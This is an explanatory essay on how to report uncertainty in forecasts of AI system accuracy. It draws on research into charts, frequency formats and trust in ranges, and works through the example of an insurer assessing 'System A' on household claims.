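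Choosing a better format may help readers only a little. *Visualizing Uncertainty to Promote Clinicians' Understanding of Measurement Error* compared five ways of presenting patients' test scores to Dutch and Norwegian clinicians. The dot plot modestly reduced errors in their probability estimates after very little instruction, but most clinicians made the right decision with any of the formats.

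Marking the average prominently can distract readers from the spread. In *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020) tested four kinds of chart with and without averages added. Adding averages slightly biased both estimates and decisions. An insurer that prints "64%" in large type above the dots might cause the same problem.

Charts that show only group averages can also mislead readers. *Dispersion vs Disparity* (2022) found that showing the variation within social groups made viewers less likely to attribute differences between groups to traits of the people in them. A chart with one average for each AI developer might similarly lead a buyer to judge a new system by its developer's name, even if that developer's systems differ widely.

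### Frequencies and percentages

The sentence "System A has a 64% chance of being right" leaves out what the 64% is a share of. A reader might think that System A gets 64% of each claim right, or that 64% of experts would agree with it. For the same reason, *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write medical decision aids, recommends "every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes", or the same sentence with "10%", over "the chance of developing diabetes is 10%", which does not name the group.

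Researchers disagree about whether "10 in 100" is better than "10%". *Beyond Fracture Probability* (2026) reports that people consistently find frequencies easier to understand, and recommends a picture of 100 figures with some highlighted. *What Is My Cancer Risk?* reports that people understand percentages and frequencies about equally well, and understand both better than formats such as odds ratios. Frequencies can make people overestimate a risk because they imagine the few who are affected, but percentages are harder to use when a reader has to combine several.

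Readers at the insurer will sometimes have to combine percentages. On 500 old claims, System A was right on 95% of the simple ones and 60% of the complex ones, and a fifth of the claims were complex. Few people could work out from these percentages what share of the errors were on complex claims. The share is easier to see in frequencies. Out of every 100 claims, System A got 4 of the 80 simple ones wrong and 8 of the 20 complex ones, so complex claims accounted for 8 of the 12 errors.

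For a single probability, either format works if the sentence names the group. Words alone are worse than either. *What Is My Cancer Risk?* reports that a "small" risk means 2% to some people and 10% to others, so readers will interpret "System A is fairly likely to succeed" as different forecasts.

### Whether a stated range lowers trust

An organisation might leave out the range because it fears that readers will trust it less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. Participants read short news-style texts about subjects such as unemployment, tigers in India and migration. Some texts gave only an estimate. Others added a numerical range, or a sentence saying that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The pooled effects, compared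 with the estimate alone and measured in standard deviations, were:

| Effect on | Numerical range | Sentence in words |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Giving a numerical range barely reduces readers' trust in the source. Some loss of trust in the number itself is reasonable, since readers have learned that it is uncertain. People's prior attitudes to migration, a topic that divides opinion in the UK, did not change how they reacted to the range.

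The researchers then ran an experiment on the live BBC News website, with 1,531 readers of an article about UK unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an estimate of 3.9% made the figure seem slightly more uncertain and had no detectable effect on trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist. Writing only "an estimated 3.9%" had no clear effect on any of these measures. In the online experiments, too, people did not take "estimated" or "around" to mean that a number was uncertain.

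In one of the online experiments, van der Bles and colleagues also halved or doubled the width of the range. Participants judged the number about equally uncertain whatever the width, perhaps because they had nothing to compare the range with. This is a problem for the insurer, since its two ranges differ mainly in width. A report should therefore explain what the width means for the decision, for example that System A could be much better than the insurer needs or much too inaccurate to use.

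The evidence on trust is less reassuring for forecasts. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023) cites a study in which people expressed less trust in scientists after seeing a range for future COVID-19 deaths than after seeing a single number. Readers also react differently to ranges. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (2019), between 25% and 49% of participants in a group of earlier studies saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

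An insurer that publishes "64%" without a range could still lose more trust later than one that includes a range, if the result turns out to be 45% or 88%. None of these experiments followed readers until the outcome was known, so they can't show whether giving a range early protects trust after that.

### Current practice in AI evaluation

Forecasts of AI systems' results often come without any range, as with OpenAI's for GPT-5.4 and the consultant's for METR's time horizons.

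METR publishes intervals with its estimates, and in January 2026 one of its researchers wrote a note to correct common misreadings of them. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under 2 hours to over 20 hours, and the researcher had "no idea" whether the true time horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Intervals had historically run from about half the estimate to about double it, and they were getting wider as systems began to solve most of the problems. Comparisons between systems are somewhat more precise, but the researcher still considers it pointless to ask whether a new system is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

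The note also lists uncertainties that the intervals don't include. Time horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software work. Different conventions for measuring human times could change an estimate by more than a quarter. A time horizon of 5 hours also doesn't mean that a company can give the system all work that takes less than 5 hours. Some work is worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time, and METR would need about 300 highly varied problems of each length to measure success rates of 99%.

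This note is unusually frank, and it separates the uncertainty that METR calculated from the uncertainty it did not. But people who see only a chart of time horizons won't read the note, so METR could put the most important part in the chart's caption, for example: "The bars show uncertainty from the choice of software problems. Other kinds of work may give very different results."

According to Princeton University's comment of March 2026, the initial public draft of NIST's voluntary guidance, AI 800-2, asks testers to quantify statistical uncertainty, share details of the evaluation and qualify their claims. The draft names two sources of variation, chance in the system's answers and the choice of questions, and suggests publishing results for single questions as well as totals. It also warns that the analysis may leave out the effects of prompt format and the test environment.

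Those two sources leave out the spread between tasks and between systems, which a forecast for a new task or an untested system has to include.

The Princeton researchers recommend that NIST also ask for reporting on how results vary from run to run on each case, how severe the failures are, and how much rewording a request changes the result. They also want claims to include whether a person will check the system's work, since 90% accuracy may be good enough only if someone does. The insurer's handlers read every recommendation the system makes, and the insurer should state this in its report.

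### A report on System A

Before testing System A on claims, the insurer could write this:

| Item | Wording |
|---|---|
| Average | Systems that score 85% on the public benchmark get about 64% of household claims right on average. The 95% confidence interval for this average is 51% to 77%. It is not a range for System A. |
| System A | The insurer has not tested System A on claims. Its accuracy will probably be between 36% and 92% (95% prediction interval), with 64% as the central forecast. It could be excellent or unusable. |
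| Next claim | Of every 100 household claims, System A should get about 64 right. Nobody can yet tell which, so a handler has to check every recommendation. |
| Task covered | Recommending whether to pay household claims, as marked by experienced handlers. The test contained no flood claims. |
| Comparison systems | Twelve, from four developers, all run on the same claims test. |
| Past coverage | Six of the last seven 95% prediction intervals contained the system's actual result. |
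| Date and version | 1 October 2026. Valid for System A with its present model, prompts, tools and settings. |

The number of comparison systems shows readers how little data the forecast rests on. Past coverage shows how well the method has worked, measured by how often its intervals contained the actual result. Here we checked the sixth system onward, forecasting each one only from the systems released before it. Six successes out of seven are weak evidence that the method works, with a Wilson interval from 49% to 97%, but two out of seven would have been a clear warning. The date and version help readers notice when the forecast no longer applies.

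A misleading report could use only correct numbers:

> System A scored 85% (±2.2 points) on a benchmark of 1,000 questions about business documents. Based on results from twelve systems, its expected accuracy on household claims is 64% (95% interval 51% to 77%).

The second sentence names System A but gives the interval for an average. It also leaves out the kind of interval, the forecast's track record and that nobody has run System A on a claim. The 1,000 questions make the forecast look well supported, but they are little help in estimating how far System A lies from the regression line.

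Suppose the insurer then tests System A on 500 old claims and it gets 440 right, or 88%. This is inside the prediction interval of 36% to 92% but outside the confidence interval of 51% to 77%. Readers of the two reports would draw different conclusions:

| | Range read as 51% to 77% | Range read as 36% to 92% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of 80% or more, before the test | 1 in 100 | 1 in 9 |
| Chance of 88% or more, before the test | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 25 |

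A manager who needed 80% and believed the narrower range might have rejected System A without testing it. If the manager tested it anyway and it scored 88%, they would have reason to think something was wrong with the test, such as claims leaking into the system's training data. With the correct range, 88% is a good, somewhat surprising result that justifies rechecking the marking but needs no special explanation.

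The insurer should then replace the forecast with the measured result. It would now report that System A gets 88% of claims right on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 85% to 91% for claims with the same mix. For a batch, it could write that System A will probably get between 39 and 49 of the next 50 claims right. For the next claim, it can now give separate rates for each kind, about 95 of every 100 simple claims right and about 60 of every 100 complex ones.

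### Whether a wide range is any use

A range from 36% to 92% shows readers how uncertain the forecast is, though a manager might object that they could have guessed that range themselves. The objection has some force, because people may pass over a hesitant forecast for a confident one. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, warns that experts' knowledge may have negative value if they express it so hesitantly that overstated claims push it aside, or if it induces unwarranted confidence. It also argues that knowledge has little practical value unless people know how sound it is.

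The wide range also helps the insurer decide whether to pay for a test. Suppose the insurer gains $10,000 from a year of using System A for every percentage point of accuracy above 60%, and loses $10,000 for every point below. At the central forecast of 64%, the expected gain is $40,000, so without a test, the insurer would use System A.

There is a 38% chance that System A's accuracy is below 60%, and if it is, the average shortfall is about 8.5 points. A perfect test would let the insurer avoid these losses, which average 0.38 × 8.5 = 3.2 points, or $32,000. A test of 200 old claims sometimes puts accuracy on the wrong side of 60% when the true figure is close to it, so this test is worth slightly less, about $30,000. If marking costs $50 a claim, the test costs $10,000 and is clearly worth running.

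An insurer that took 51% to 77% as the range for System A would get a different answer:

| Range believed for System A | Chance of accuracy below 60% | Value of testing 200 claims | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% to 92% | 38% | about $30,000 | $10,000 |
| 51% to 77% | 25% | about $6,000 | $10,000 |

It would skip a test worth three times its cost. These values depend on the invented gains and losses and on the assumption that forecast errors follow a bell curve, but any insurer can do the same calculation with its own figures.

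A wide range does not always justify a test. If the insurer broke even at 30% accuracy instead of 60%, nearly all of the range from 36% to 92% would lead to the same decision. The test of 200 claims would then be worth less than $100 for deciding whether to use System A, though the insurer might still want to run it to find out which claims the handlers should check.
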